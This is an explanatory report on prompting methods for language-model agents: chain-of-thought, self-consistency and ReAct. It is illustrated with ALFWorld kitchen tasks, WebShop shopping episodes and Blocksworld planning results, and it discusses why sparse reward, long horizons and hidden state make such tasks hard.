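# Chain-of-thought, ReAct and tree-of-thought prompting for long-horizon agents, and their limits when reward is sparse

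## What makes a task long, sparsely rewarded and partly hidden?

Chain-of-thought, ReAct and tree-of-thought prompting get a large language model to reason in text before or while it acts, without altering the model. In chain-of-thought prompting, the model writes intermediate steps before it answers. ReAct, from "reason" and "act", interleaves such steps with actions whose results the model can read. In tree-of-thought prompting, the model writes several candidate steps, scores them and searches among them. Researchers introduced these methods in 2022 and 2023, and much of the interest since then has been in agents, which are systems where a language model takes a series of actions to reach a goal.

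A task is long when it requires many decisions in a row, sparsely rewarded when the agent sees no sign of success until the very end, and partly hidden when the agent can't see the whole situation. These conditions tend to occur together, but they are different problems, and a method that helps with one may not help with another. The simple kitchen task of heating an egg and putting it on a countertop illustrates all three.

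### The agent loop

On its own, a language model only reads text and writes a continuation. Programmers turn it into an agent by running it in a loop with an environment, such as a game, a website or a computer's command line. The environment supplies an observation in text, the model responds with an action, and the environment carries out the action and supplies the next observation. This repeats until the task ends. The software that runs the loop, passes on the observations and keeps whatever notes or history the model gets to see is called the harness. *Agentic Large Language Models* (Van Duijn, van der Meer and colleagues, 2026) gives the relation as agentic LLM = LLM + harness, where LLM stands for large language model.

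In the paper that introduced ReAct, Yao, Zhao and colleagues (2022) describe the loop as follows. At step $t$ the agent receives an observation $o_t$ and chooses an action $a_t$ according to a policy $\pi(a_t \mid c_t)$, which assigns a probability to each possible action given the context $c_t$. The context is the history so far, $c_t = (o_1, a_1, \dots, o_{t-1}, a_{t-1}, o_t)$. For a language model, the context is its input text, and the policy is its probability distribution over what to write next.

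An episode is one complete attempt at a task, ending in success, failure or time-out. Its trajectory is the record of the observations, actions and any thoughts in that attempt. A thought is reasoning text that the model writes and that does not change the environment. A task's horizon is the number of successive decisions it requires. *The Horizon Gap* (Chen, Wang and Qu, 2026), a survey of 1,547 papers on long-running agents, treats the horizon as a property of the task and its environment, regardless of which system attempts it. The horizon also depends on what counts as one action. "Go to the fridge" is a single decision for an agent that issues commands in words, but a long series of turns and steps for a robot that has to steer itself there.

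The remaining factor is reward, a number that scores what the agent has achieved. Reinforcement learning, a branch of machine learning, trains a system by trial and error to find a policy that collects as much reward as possible. Reward is dense when it follows every useful action and sparse when it arrives rarely, often only once, at the end of the episode.

### The egg

*ALFWorld* (Shridhar, Yuan and colleagues, 2020) turns ALFRED, a benchmark in which a simulated robot does chores from camera images, into household games that an agent plays by reading and typing text. In some tasks, the agent only has to find an object and put it somewhere. In others, it has to clean, heat or cool the object first, examine it under a lamp, or collect two of a kind. There are 3,553 training games, and 134 test games set in rooms that do not appear in the training set. *SGG-ReflAct* (Jung and Jung, September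 2026) still tests agents on a standard set of 134 games.

A prompt in *Test-Time Mixture of World Models for Embodied Agents in Dynamic Environments* (2026) lists ten commands: go to, take, put, open, close, toggle, heat, cool, clean and look. Most of them need an object or a place, so the number of choices at any moment is larger. *Group-in-Group Policy Optimization for LLM Agent Training* (Feng, Xue and colleagues, 2025) reproduces one situation in which the agent could choose among about 35 commands.

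They also print a complete run of the egg task. The game opens with a list of 36 places in the kitchen, including nine cabinets, thirteen drawers and two countertops, but does not show what is in them. The agent finished in ten actions.

| Action | Result |
|---|---|
| 1. Go to the fridge | It is closed |
| 2. Open the fridge | A bowl, a pan, a plate and a potato |
| 3. Go to countertop 1 | Vegetables and utensils, no egg |
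| 4. Go to countertop 2 | Three eggs, among other things |
| 5. Take egg 1 | The agent holds the egg |
| 6. Go to the microwave | It is closed |
| 7. Open the microwave | It is empty |
| 8. Heat egg 1 with the microwave | The egg is hot |
| 9. Go to countertop 1 | The same objects as before |
| 10. Put egg 1 on countertop 1 | Task complete |

The agent in this run was Qwen2.5-7B, a fairly small model that Feng and colleagues had already trained on ALFWorld, so the run illustrates the task but isn't evidence about prompting. They gave 10 points for a completed task and 0 otherwise, and deducted 0.1 for each invalid command. No action before the tenth earned a point.

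Ten actions is a short run. Yao, Zhao and colleagues note that some ALFWorld games have more than 50 locations and take an expert more than 50 steps to solve. Feng and colleagues allowed their agents up to 50 steps, by which time the text of an episode can exceed 20,000 tokens (words or fragments of words).

ALFRED also has a finer score, the share of goal conditions a run meets. For "put a hot potato on the countertop", a run that leaves a cold potato there gets a third of the marks. Shridhar and colleagues report this score when they compare agents afterwards, but the agent never sees it during a run.

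### The shopping trip

WebShop, the other environment that comes up again and again in this literature, is a simulated online store. Yao, Chen and colleagues (2022), in *WebShop*, filled it with 1.18 million products that they scraped from Amazon and paid crowd workers to write 12,087 shopping instructions. The agent types a search query, then clicks its way through results, product pages, options such as size and colour, and pages of further detail. It can go back and search again. Clicking "Buy" ends the episode, and only then does a reward between 0 and 1 arrive:

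$$r = r_{\text{type}} \times \frac{\text{attributes matched} + \text{options matched} + \text{price within limit}}{\text{attributes wanted} + \text{options wanted} + 1}$$

The last term in the numerator is 1 or 0. The factor $r_{\text{type}}$ lowers the score when the product is the wrong type, because even products as different as butter and plant-based meat can share many attributes. One instruction asks for a black-and-blue sneaker that is good in the rain, has puffy soles and costs less than 90 dollars. It specifies two attributes (waterproof, soft sole), one option (the colour) and a price. A waterproof shoe in the right colour at the right price, but with a hard sole, scores 3/4. Yao, Chen and colleagues count an episode as a success only when the score is exactly 1.

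WebShop gives partial credit, while ALFWorld's reward is all or nothing, but both give the reward only at the end of an episode. A WebShop score of 0.75 also doesn't show what the agent got wrong. Episodes are moderate in length on average and occasionally long. Expert human shoppers visited an average of 11.3 pages per episode, and 114 in one episode.

### Why a rare signal is hard

A long task is hard to learn by trial and error when reward comes only at the end. Suppose an agent chooses among 10 actions at each of 20 steps and is rewarded only if it follows the one correct sequence. An agent that chooses at random finds that sequence one time in $10^{20}$. At a million attempts per second, $10^{20}$ attempts take about three million years. Failed attempts also don't show the agent where it went wrong, because an error at the last step earns the same zero as an error at the first.

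Now let a signal follow each correct step. The agent tries actions at the first step until the signal comes, which takes ten tries on average, keeps that action and moves on. Twenty steps at ten tries each is about 200 tries. With $b$ actions and $n$ steps, the search grows like $b^n$ in the one case and like $b \times n$ in the other. (This assumes that a wrong try costs one try and does not undo earlier progress. In a kitchen that is mostly true. In a shop, or with a live database, it may not be.)

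Real tasks are easier than the toy version in that many sequences succeed: there were three eggs and two countertops, and the agent had more moves than it needed. But they are also harder, because each step offers more choices. Shridhar and colleagues first tried to train an agent by reinforcement learning, with a reward only for completing a goal, and the agent had to compose each command token by token. They estimated the chance of randomly producing a valid ten-token command at $7.02 \times 10^{-44}$. The agent made almost no progress, and they switched to having it imitate a rule-based expert.

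Language models greatly improve these odds because they don't start from random play. A model trained on a lot of ordinary text will look for an egg in the fridge before the toaster. The run above began this way, though the guess was wrong and used up two moves. Much of what prompting achieves on sparse-reward tasks comes from such guesses, so it matters a lot whether the environment resembles situations described in the model's training text.

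Reward is distinct from observation. ALFWorld gives no reward until the end of a task, but its observations do confirm steps such as picking up an egg. They don't show whether that step was useful, so the agent has to judge this from its own understanding of the task.

### Which action mattered?

Credit assignment is the problem of working out which earlier decisions caused a later outcome, such as a reward. Pignatelli, Ferret and colleagues (2023), in *A Survey of Temporal Credit Assignment in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, trace the problem to the computer scientist Marvin Minsky, who in 1961 described it as distributing credit for a success among the many decisions involved.

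In the egg run, the 10 points are for all ten actions together. Taking the egg and heating it were necessary. Opening the fridge was a sensible thing to try, but the run would have succeeded without it. Anyone who knows kitchens can see how much each action contributed, but you can't work that out from the score alone.

A failed run is even harder to learn from. If the agent had put the egg down cold and then searched drawers until the 50-step limit, the score of 0 would apply to all fifty actions, though the cause was a single omission about forty steps earlier. An agent that went straight to countertop 2 would have finished in seven actions, but one such success cannot show whether it chose well or was lucky. Pignatelli and colleagues attribute this difficulty in telling luck from good choices to delayed and uninformative feedback.

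### What the agent cannot see

A task is partially observable when the agent's observations do not reveal the full state of the environment. The egg, for example, was on countertop 2 from the start, but the agent only found out at its fourth action. The standard formal model for such tasks is the partially observable Markov decision process, or POMDP. In an ordinary Markov decision process the current state contains everything relevant to the next choice, but in a POMDP the agent receives only an observation that depends on the state. The latest observation is therefore not enough, and a good policy has to use the whole history. When the agent is at the microwave with the egg in hand, its observation does not show that countertop 1 has room, so it has to remember this.

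WebShop is also partially observable. Each page shows only part of the catalogue, and the agent never sees the list of attributes that determine the reward, so it has to infer them from titles and descriptions.

The ideal way to handle hidden information is to maintain a belief state, a probability distribution over the possible hidden states given the observations so far. Before the first move, the egg might be in any of 36 places, with the fridge much more likely than the others. After the second move, the fridge is ruled out and the other places become likelier. A language model doesn't maintain this distribution and relies on its text, which can be wrong. At the eighth action of the egg run, the agent's thought placed the egg on countertop 2, although the agent had been carrying it for three moves. It still chose the right action, apparently because the harness listed "heat egg 1 with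 microwave 1" among the permitted commands. Jung and Jung, who also treat these tasks as POMDPs, blame such errors for what they call hallucinated actions, commands that do not fit the environment's actual state.

### Long task, long context, long memory

People use "long-horizon" loosely, and Chen and colleagues distinguish it from long context and long-term memory. A long-horizon task requires many decisions. A model with a long context can attend to many tokens at once, and a system with long-term memory keeps information from one step or session available at a much later one. Any of these can occur without the others.

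Feng and colleagues' set-up combines a long horizon with a short context. An ALFWorld episode could exceed 20,000 tokens, but they capped the prompt at 2,048 and included only the two most recent past observations and actions. By its sixth action, the agent could no longer see what it had found in the fridge. This makes the environment more hidden than it needs to be, since facts the agent has already observed become unknown again. Conversely, a model with an enormous context window has no useful long-term memory if it starts every session from scratch. A chatbot that stores its user's preferences has long-term memory, although it may never face a task of more than two steps.

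Some researchers use "time horizon" to mean the length of the tasks an agent can complete at a fixed success rate, measured by how long they would take a human. That describes the agent's ability, whereas "horizon" in this report means a count of decisions.

### Learning without changing the weights

Prompting does not change a model's weights, the numbers set in training that determine how it responds to text. Yao, Zhao and colleagues gave a frozen model, PaLM-540B, a few worked examples to imitate. In their notation, the only effect of a thought $\hat{a}_t$ is to extend the context, $c_{t+1} = (c_t, \hat{a}_t)$.

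Everything a prompted agent learns during a run must therefore be in its text. After the second action, only a line or two in the context records that the fridge holds no egg. If the harness deletes those lines, the agent is as likely to open the fridge as it was at the start. The reward arrives after the last action and changes nothing in the model. An agent that has failed the same game a hundred times therefore begins the next attempt exactly as it began the first, unless the harness carries over some text from earlier attempts.

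In training, by contrast, the reward adjusts the model's weights, so what it learns remains after the text is gone. Feng and colleagues describe a shift in research from prompting frozen models towards this kind of training. Van Duijn and colleagues, looking at language models more broadly, see learning at the time of use becoming more common alongside it. In practice, the two are now combined. A reasoning model, such as OpenAI's o1 or DeepSeek's R1, is trained, usually by reinforcement learning, to write long reasoning before it answers, even when the prompt doesn't ask for it.

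## What does chain-of-thought prompting do, and can it produce a plan?

In 2022, before reasoning models existed, users had to get a model to write out its working. Wei, Wang and colleagues (2022) did this in *Chain-of-Thought Prompting Elicits Reasoning in Large Language Models* with exemplars, which are worked examples that the model imitates. An ordinary few-shot prompt contains a few questions with their answers, and Wei and colleagues added the intermediate steps. In one exemplar, the question is how many tennis balls Roger has if he starts with 5 and buys 2 cans of 3. The ordinary version gives only the answer, 11, while the chain-of-thought version first shows that 2 cans of 3 make 6 balls and that 5 + 6 = 11.

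Their best-known result is on GSM8K, a set of grade-school maths word problems. Google's 540-billion-parameter PaLM model solved 17.9% of them with ordinary exemplars and 56.9% with eight chain-of-thought exemplars. The method did not help small models. The 8-billion-parameter PaLM went from 4.9% to 4.1%, and models of that size tended to write fluent but illogical steps. Plaat and colleagues point out in *Agentic Large Language Models* that the size a model needs to benefit has been falling since those 2022 results, partly because developers now train models on step-by-step reasoning.

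*Large Language Models are Zero-Shot Reasoners* (Kojima, Gu and colleagues, 2022) dispensed with exemplars and put "Let's think step by step" at the start of the model's answer. The method calls the model once to get the reasoning, then again to get the answer, with the reasoning and a phrase such as "Therefore, the answer is" added to the end of the prompt. It raised the accuracy of a version of OpenAI's GPT-3 on GSM8K from 10.4% to 40.7%, compared with 48.7% for eight chain-of-thought exemplars. A single sentence containing no maths produced most of the gain, which suggests that the exemplars helped mostly by making the model write steps, and much less by teaching it how to solve the problems.

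### Thoughts first, then an answer

Let $x$ be the prompt, including the question. In direct answering, the model samples an answer $y$ from $p(y \mid x)$. In chain-of-thought prompting it samples thoughts $z_1, \dots, z_n$ one after another, and then an answer that depends on all of them:

$$z_i \sim p(z_i \mid x, z_1, \dots, z_{i-1}), \qquad y \sim p(y \mid x, z_1, \dots, z_n)$$

Only the text in front of the answer differs.

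This can help because a network does a roughly fixed amount of computation for each token it writes, so an answer written straight away gets no more computation for a hard question than for an easy one. Every extra token adds another pass through the network, and each pass can use the partial results already in the text. Once "6 tennis balls" is in the text, the remaining problem is 5 + 6.

Wei and colleagues tried to separate these effects with LaMDA 137B, another Google model, which scored 6.5% on GSM8K with ordinary exemplars and 14.3% with chains of thought. When they had it write a row of dots before the answer, about as long as the equation it needed, it scored 6.4%. When they put the reasoning after the answer, it scored 6.1%. So extra tokens alone weren't enough, and the model had to write meaningful steps before the answer.

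A single chain is fragile, since one slip in the middle can spoil everything after it. Wang, Wei and colleagues (2022), in *Self-Consistency Improves Chain of Thought Reasoning in Language Models*, therefore sampled $m$ separate chains for the same question, ignored the reasoning and took a majority vote over the answers $y^{(1)}, \dots, y^{(m)}$:

$$\hat{y} = \arg\max_{y} \sum_{i=1}^{m} \mathbf{1}[y^{(i)} = y]$$

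The bracket equals 1 when chain $i$ gave the answer $y$ and 0 otherwise. With 40 chains, PaLM 540B's accuracy on GSM8K rose from 56.5% to 74.4%.

The vote can come out right even when most chains are wrong. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) describes a model that is right 30% of the time. Out of 40 chains, about 12 would reach the correct answer, while the other 28 might be split among ten different wrong answers. The vote fails if the wrong chains share a mistake. Wang and colleagues also tried weighting each vote by the probability the model gave to that chain, but this made almost no difference because the model rated correct and incorrect chains as about equally likely. This suggests that any method that depends on a model scoring its own work could have the same problem.

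Voting also works only when sampled answers can match. Wang and colleagues limit the method to problems whose answers come from a fixed set, such as numbers or multiple-choice options. Forty sampled plans for heating an egg might each differ in some detail, such as which cabinet to check first, so every plan would get one vote.

### What a chain lacks

Each thought depends only on the prompt and earlier thoughts, so a chain adds no new information about the world. In the kitchen from the previous section, reasoning before the first move could not reveal which of the 36 places held the egg. The model can write that the egg is probably in the fridge, but if it writes that the egg *is* in the fridge, later steps will build on that claim. Yao, Zhao and colleagues found that invented facts were a major cause of chain-of-thought errors on factual questions.

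A chain of thought is also linear, with no step that makes the model return to an option it passed over earlier. The model can write "that doesn't work, go back", but the exemplars of 2022 went straight to the right answer, so they did little to encourage backtracking. *LLMs Can Plan Only If We Tell Them* (2025) gives this linearity as a reason why chain-of-thought is poorly suited to planning. It also reports that models lose track of the current state as they write out a plan.

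### Stacking blocks

Blocksworld is a good test of whether chain-of-thought prompting can produce a plan. The task is to rearrange towers of blocks into a goal arrangement, moving one block at a time and only from the top of a tower. The prompt describes the whole starting position and every move has a predictable effect, so the only difficulty is getting a long sequence of moves right. A program can check whether a plan is valid.

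In *Chain of Thoughtlessness?*, Stechly, Valmeekam and Kambhampati (2024) used a very easy version of the block-stacking task, where all the blocks start on the table and the goal is a single stack. The solver only has to find the bottom block and add the others in the order given. They wrote prompts ranging from fully general ones to ones written for just this kind of problem, and tested them on 261 problems.

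| Prompt | GPT-4 | GPT-4 Turbo | Claude 3 Opus |
|---|---|---|---|
| The problem alone | 3.8% | 19.1% | 10.0% |
| "Let's think step by step" | 5.0% | 21.0% | 10.3% |
| Examples that spell out the state before and after each move | 6.9% | 15.3% | 4.6% |
| Examples that unstack everything, then rebuild | 51.3% | 37.1% | 37.1% |
| Examples that build one stack from the table | 59.3% | 40.6% | 24.5% |

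Stechly and colleagues conclude that chain-of-thought helps only when the examples are extremely specific to the problem, which seems a bit too strong given these results. The "unstack everything, then rebuild" procedure solves any Blocksworld problem. Prompting with it got GPT-4 to 51.3%, and Claude 3 Opus did better with it than with the narrower prompt. But the procedure is for a single toy domain, and somebody had to write it out by hand. The two prompts that would carry over to other planning problems were nearly useless.

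More seriously, accuracy fell steeply beyond a handful of blocks, whichever prompt the model had. The examples showed stacks of two or three blocks, and the test problems went up to 20. Someone who had understood the procedure would keep applying it to taller stacks. Self-consistency made the scores worse.

One explanation is that small errors accumulate. A model that gets each step right 95% of the time will get 20 steps right only 36% of the time. Stechly and colleagues tested this with nested arithmetic in which every intermediate result is a single digit, so only 118 distinct operations can come up. The five models they checked got all of these right, but GPT-4 Turbo, the model they tested on long expressions, still failed on them. They infer that the models copied the form of the examples without learning the procedure. That inference is uncertain, since a model might compute 3 + 4 perfectly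 on its own and still make a mistake in the middle of a long expression, for instance by picking the wrong pair of brackets. Either way, chain-of-thought prompting did not give these models a method that worked regardless of length. Wei and colleagues had already found a similar drop with length. After seeing examples that joined the last letters of two words, PaLM 540B scored 94.8% on three words and 63.0% on four.

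### Reasoning models on the same problems

Within months, the first reasoning model did much better. *LLMs Still Can't Plan; Can LRMs?* (Valmeekam, Stechly and Kambhampati, 2024) tested OpenAI's o1-preview on 600 Blocksworld problems of three to five blocks from the PlanBench benchmark. The model solved 97.8%, compared with 62.6% for the best earlier model. On Mystery Blocksworld, which uses the same problems with misleading names for the blocks and moves, it solved 52.8%, while no earlier model had reached 5%. It still struggled with longer plans, solving 23.6% of 110 larger problems that needed at least 20 moves. Given 100 problems that had been made impossible, it recognised 27 as impossible and wrote out a full plan for 54.

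*Frontier Large Language Models Rival State-of-the-Art Planners* (Corrêa, Pereira and Seipp, 2025) used much harder problems, with 45 new tasks in each of eight planning domains and up to 477 blocks in the Blocksworld tasks. The models had no tools. Their prompt contained the formal rules, two worked examples from other domains and a list of common pitfalls. The paper compared the models with classical planners, which are programs that search for a valid plan.

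| System | Blocksworld (of 45) | All domains (of 360) | All domains, names replaced by random strings |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| GPT-4.1 | 3 | 20 | 0 |
| GPT-5 | 21 | 205 | 152 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 34 | 245 | 231 |
| Best classical planner | 29 | 234 | 234 |

Many of the successful plans ran to hundreds of steps. In Blocksworld, Gemini's reasoning often followed the "unstack everything, then rebuild" strategy that Stechly and colleagues had written out by hand for GPT-4. Gemini came up with the strategy unprompted and followed it for far longer than GPT-4 did.

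Some of this performance may come from memorisation. Even with random names, Gemini 3.1 Pro often recognised Blocksworld, which was surely in its training data, from its structure. But in the four domains it never recognised, it solved almost as many tasks with random names as with real ones. The models also need clusters of specialised chips, whereas a classical planner often needs only seconds on one processor.

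In *Analysis of Optimality of Large Language Models on Planning Problems*, Bohnet, Mozer and colleagues (2026) tested whether such plans are also as short as possible. Gemini 3 Pro produced optimal plans for some problems with more than 100 goal blocks, while LAMA, a classical planner that accepts any valid plan, began to struggle at about 25. The reasoning text contained signs that the model simulates the moves one by one. The model became unreliable as problems grew, failing some and solving others of similar size. When each tower contained two goal blocks, so that the model could no longer clear the towers independently, about 58% of its plans were still valid, but only 10% were optimal, down from 21%.

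Smaller models now do well on the older tests too. *Gemini 3 Flash* averaged about 97% on four PlanBench sets, including Mystery Blocksworld, according to *End-to-end PDDL Planning with Hardcoded and Dynamic Agents* (2025).

The claim that language models cannot write a valid plan was about right for the models of 2022 to mid-2024, but it is wrong now. The improvement came mostly from training, because the prompts in these later tests were plain. All of these problems came with a full description of the starting position and the rules, which an agent looking for an egg does not have.

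### Does it still help to ask for steps?

Chain-of-thought helps mainly on symbolic, maths and logic tasks. *To CoT or not to CoT?* (Sprague, Yin and colleagues, 2024) collected 1,218 comparisons of chain-of-thought with direct answering from 110 papers. The average gain was 14.2 points on symbolic tasks, 12.3 on maths and 6.9 on logic. On everything else, accuracy was 56.8% with chain-of-thought and 56.1% without. The paper's own tests of 14 models on 20 datasets showed a similar pattern. On MMLU, a broad exam-style benchmark, as much as 95% of the gain came from questions where an equals sign appeared in the question or the model's output.

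They also split the maths and logic problems into setting up a formal plan, such as a set of equations, and carrying it out. Chain-of-thought mostly helped with carrying out the plan, and a conventional solver program did that even better. Written steps added almost nothing on commonsense questions, and an agent makes a commonsense judgement when it guesses that an egg is probably in the fridge. However, these questions were each answered in one go, and an agent can also use its text to keep track of what it has done.

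Worked examples have performed worst with newer models. In *Soft Guidance Starts to Outperform CoT Prompting as LLMs Improve*, Pushkin, Jiang and colleagues (2026) tested three models from 2024, each with 7 to 8 billion parameters, on GSM8K. Mathstral, which its developer had tuned for maths, solved 83.8% of problems with no added prompt and at most 74.2% with worked examples from the dataset. The researchers think that imitating someone else's format distracts a model that already has its own way of reasoning. Adding "Let's think step by step" raised Mathstral's score by about 2 points and that of the general-purpose Llama 3.1, which otherwise often answered before reasoning, by 14.

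Written reasoning can still improve a model's answers when the instruction to reason adds little. *Spontaneous reasoning reorders language models' gains from chain-of-thought* (Ariel, Hadad and colleagues, 2026) showed that the usual comparison is faulty, because many models reason in writing even when the prompt asks for the answer alone. Even when told never to show their working, 29 open-weight models answered at length a third of the time. The paper therefore used a stricter baseline, which began the final answer for the model and cut it off after 16 tokens. On competition maths problems, chain-of-thought raised the score of the commercial model Qwen4-Max, with its reasoning mode off, by 2.7 points over the answers it gave on request, which is roughly the effect of the instruction. The gain over the forced answers was 16.0 points, which is the effect of the written steps. The flagship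 models of three leading developers no longer let users switch reasoning off, so the instruction is close to redundant for them.

Long reasoning isn't always the best use of tokens, either. In *Reasoning Models Can Be Effective Without Thinking* (2025), models that skipped their long thinking and sampled several short answers were about as likely, or more likely, to get at least one right, with far fewer tokens. That is useful when something can pick out the right answer, such as a test suite for code. An agent partway through a sparse-reward task usually has no such check, and it may not be able to undo failed attempts.

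## How does ReAct combine reasoning with action, and why does it work?

An agent can't find out where an object is by reasoning alone, so ReAct interleaves reasoning and actions in one stream of text. A thought can then steer the next action, and the result of that action can correct the next thought.

### Thinking as an extra kind of action

Yao and colleagues define the method by enlarging the set of things an agent may do. Let $\mathcal{A}$ be the commands that the environment accepts, such as "go to fridge 1", and let $\mathcal{L}$ be all possible text. A ReAct agent chooses from

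$$\hat{\mathcal{A}} = \mathcal{A} \cup \mathcal{L}$$

What happens next depends on which of the two the model writes:

$$c_{t+1} = \begin{cases} (c_t, a_t, o_{t+1}) & \text{after a command } a_t \in \mathcal{A} \\ (c_t, \hat{a}_t) & \text{after a thought } \hat{a}_t \in \mathcal{L} \end{cases}$$

A command returns an observation, while a thought only adds text that the model reads before every later choice. In ALFWorld, a thought is a line that starts with "think:", and the harness responds only with "OK".

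Because the language space $\mathcal{L}$ is unlimited, ReAct relies on a model that can already write sensible English, and on exemplars that show it what kind of thoughts to write. The exemplars are easy to make because a person only has to solve a training task and type out their thoughts along with their actions.

On question-answering tasks, the examples in the prompt have a thought before every action. On longer tasks, such as the household game ALFWorld, thoughts appear only occasionally, and the model decides when to write one. The ALFWorld examples use thoughts to break the goal into parts, note when a part is finished, choose the next part, and apply common sense about where an object is likely to be.

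### A knife, a sink and a countertop

One ALFWorld game asks for a clean knife on a countertop. PaLM-540B solved it with 16 actions and five thoughts, which the table condenses.

| Thought or action | Result |
|---|---|
| Thought: find and take a knife, clean it at the sink, put it on a countertop | OK |
| Thought: a knife may be in a cabinet, a drawer, on a countertop and so on; check them one by one | OK |
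| Go to cabinets 1 to 6, then drawers 1 to 3 | A bowl, a bottle and a mug; the other six are closed |
| Go to countertop 1 | No knife |
| Go to countertop 2 | A knife, among other things |
| Thought: found a knife, so take it next | OK |
| Take the knife | The agent holds the knife |
| Thought: took the knife, so go to the sink and clean it next | OK |
| Go to the sink, clean the knife | The knife is clean |
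| Thought: cleaned the knife, so put it on countertop 1 next | OK |
| Go to countertop 1, put the knife there | Task complete |

The first thought breaks the goal down well. The second guesses where the knife might be, but it is of little use because it lists nine of the eleven kinds of place in the kitchen, leaving out only the coffee machine and the microwave. The agent also passed six closed cabinets and drawers without opening them, so it would have missed a knife in a drawer. The other three thoughts record what the agent has just done and what it has to do next.

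The same model without thoughts started better and had the knife by its third action. Then it went back to countertop 1 and tried to clean the knife with the sink, which was elsewhere in the room, and the game replied "Nothing happens". It tried to pick up a second knife, then the one it was already holding, then returned to countertop 1 and tried the sink again. It kept repeating this cycle of six commands. In this game, the thoughts helped because they put the words "go to the sink and clean it" in the text just when the agent had to choose its next move. They did not help it find the knife.

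Yao and colleagues also tried a more rigid kind of thought, modelled on an earlier robot system called Inner Monologue, which repeatedly restated the goal and the current subgoal. In this game, the first thought was to find a *clean* knife, so the agent skipped the cleaning step. It put the dirty knife on the countertop, then repeatedly tried to put it there again. This variant solved 53% of the games at best, compared with 71% for ReAct. But this one game can mislead, because across all the cleaning games the rigid variant averaged 59% and ReAct only 39%.

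### How much the thoughts added in 2022

For each type of ALFWorld chore, Yao and colleagues wrote thoughts for three training runs and built six prompts, each with two of those runs as examples. The action-only comparison used the same runs without the thoughts.

ReAct solved 71% of the 134 test games with its best prompts, 57% on average and 48% with its worst. Acting alone solved at most 45%. Adding thoughts to the same prompts raised the score by between a third and nine-tenths, with an average relative gain of 62%, which puts the average for acting alone at about 35%. BUTLER, an agent trained to imitate 100,000 expert runs of each type of chore, solved 37%. It was a fairly weak baseline, since other researchers had already done much better by training a small GPT-2 model on 3,553 games. A version of GPT-3 solved 78% with the same ReAct prompts.

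Adding thoughts helped most on chores where the agent had to heat, cool or clean an object before putting it in place. With the best prompt for each type of chore, thoughts raised the success rate from 74% to 96% on heating, from 67% to 86% on cooling and from 42% to 58% on cleaning. The rate rose from 88% to 92% when the agent only had to move one object, and stayed at 41% when it had to move two. This pattern is consistent with the knife example.

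The choice of exemplars also mattered a lot. With the best prompt for each type of chore, scores average 64% for acting alone and 75% for ReAct, a gap of 11 points. With the single best set of prompts for all the chores, the gap was 26 points.

On WebShop, ReAct bought a product that met every requirement in 40.0% of 500 episodes, compared with 30.1% for acting without reasoning and 29.1% for an agent trained by imitation. Human experts, who looked at more products and reworded their searches more often, succeeded 59.6% of the time.

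One instruction was to buy a sixteen-pack of apple cinnamon freeze-dried banana chips for under 50 dollars. Both agents typed the same search. The action-only agent clicked on the first result, a 100-pack of strawberry banana crisps for 85 dollars, bought it and scored 0.125. The ReAct agent wrote a thought comparing the first three results with the instruction, opened the closest match, chose the right flavour and size, and scored 1. In its last thought, it mentioned a pack of 6 but then clicked on the pack of 16, so an agent's actions don't always follow from its thoughts.

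### Looking things up

ReAct's results against chain-of-thought were mixed on two factual benchmarks, HotpotQA, whose questions require facts from two or more Wikipedia passages, and Fever, which has claims to support or refute. The agent could search for a page and see its first five sentences, look up a phrase on the page, or finish with an answer.

| PaLM-540B prompt | HotpotQA | Fever |
|---|---|---|
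| Answer directly | 28.7% | 57.1% |
| Chain-of-thought | 29.4% | 56.3% |
| Vote over 21 chains | 33.4% | 60.4% |
| Act without thoughts | 25.7% | 58.9% |
| ReAct | 27.4% | 60.9% |
| ReAct, then the vote if ReAct finds no answer | 35.1% | 62.0% |
| Vote, then ReAct if fewer than half the chains agree | 34.2% | 64.6% |

To see why, Yao and colleagues read 200 HotpotQA runs, half from ReAct and half from chain-of-thought, with equal numbers of right and wrong answers. Invented facts or reasoning caused 56% of the chain-of-thought failures and none of ReAct's. But 47% of ReAct's failures were reasoning errors, compared with 16% for chain-of-thought. These included runs in which the model repeated its earlier thoughts and actions and never got out of the loop. Another 23% were searches that returned nothing useful, after which the model struggled to recover. (The remaining 29% were correct answers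 that didn't match the expected wording.)

Yao and colleagues suspect that always choosing the most probable next token causes the loops. They also think the fixed pattern of thought, action and observation makes the reasoning less flexible. Since the two methods fail in different ways, it makes sense that combining them gave the best scores. Both combinations needed only three to five sampled chains to match the score voting alone reached with 21.

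ReAct is also hard for small models. With PaLM models of 8 and 62 billion parameters, it was the worst of four prompting methods on HotpotQA, but it became the best after training on 3,000 successful runs.

### Do the thoughts do the work?

The main challenge to these results came from Verma, Bhambri and Kambhampati (2024), in *On the Brittle Foundations of ReAct Prompting for Agentic Large Language Models*. They argue that ReAct's success on ALFWorld comes neither from mixing thoughts with actions nor from what the thoughts say, but from exemplars that closely resemble the test task. They kept the original code and changed only the exemplars:

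- *Reasoning first.* They gathered all the thoughts in an exemplar into one thought at the start, so "now I find a spray bottle" became "once I find a spray bottle".
- *Placebo.* They replaced the thoughts with a stock phrase about taking a deep breath and working step by step.
- *Failed actions.* They added two commands that don't work, with the reply "Nothing happens".
- *Synonyms.* They renamed 36 objects and places in the exemplars, for example from "cabinet" to "cupboard".
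- *Other chore.* They took both exemplars from a different type of chore.

*Do Think Tags Really Help LLMs Plan?* (Bhambri, Verma and Kambhampati, 2025), the published version, adds a later GPT-4 model and an action-only baseline. The table shows its ALFWorld success rates as percentages. The GPT-3.5 models played 134 games and the others 60.

| Model | Action only | ReAct | Reasoning first | Placebo | Failed actions | Synonyms | Other chore |
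|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 34.3 | 27.6 | 46.6 | 30 | 43.3 | 1.6 | 1.6 |
| GPT-3.5 Instruct | 44 | 50.7 | 61.9 | 41 | 47 | 47.6 | 5.2 |
| GPT-4, March 2023 | not given | 23.3 | 43.3 | 36.6 | 50 | 13.3 | 0 |
| GPT-4, June 2023 | 70.0 | 26.7 | 40.0 | 36.6 | 60 | 10.0 | 3.3 |
| Claude 3 Opus | 43.3 | 56.6 | 50 | 30 | 53.3 | 50 | 6.6 |

The strongest result is that the models needed a matching exemplar somewhere in the prompt. With exemplars from another chore, every model's success rate fell below 7%, even though the chores share most of their commands. GPT-3.5 Instruct's success rate fell from 52% to 9% when it had to put two objects somewhere and the exemplar showed only one. But a prompt with one exemplar for each of the six chores worked about as well as the original in the models with room for it.

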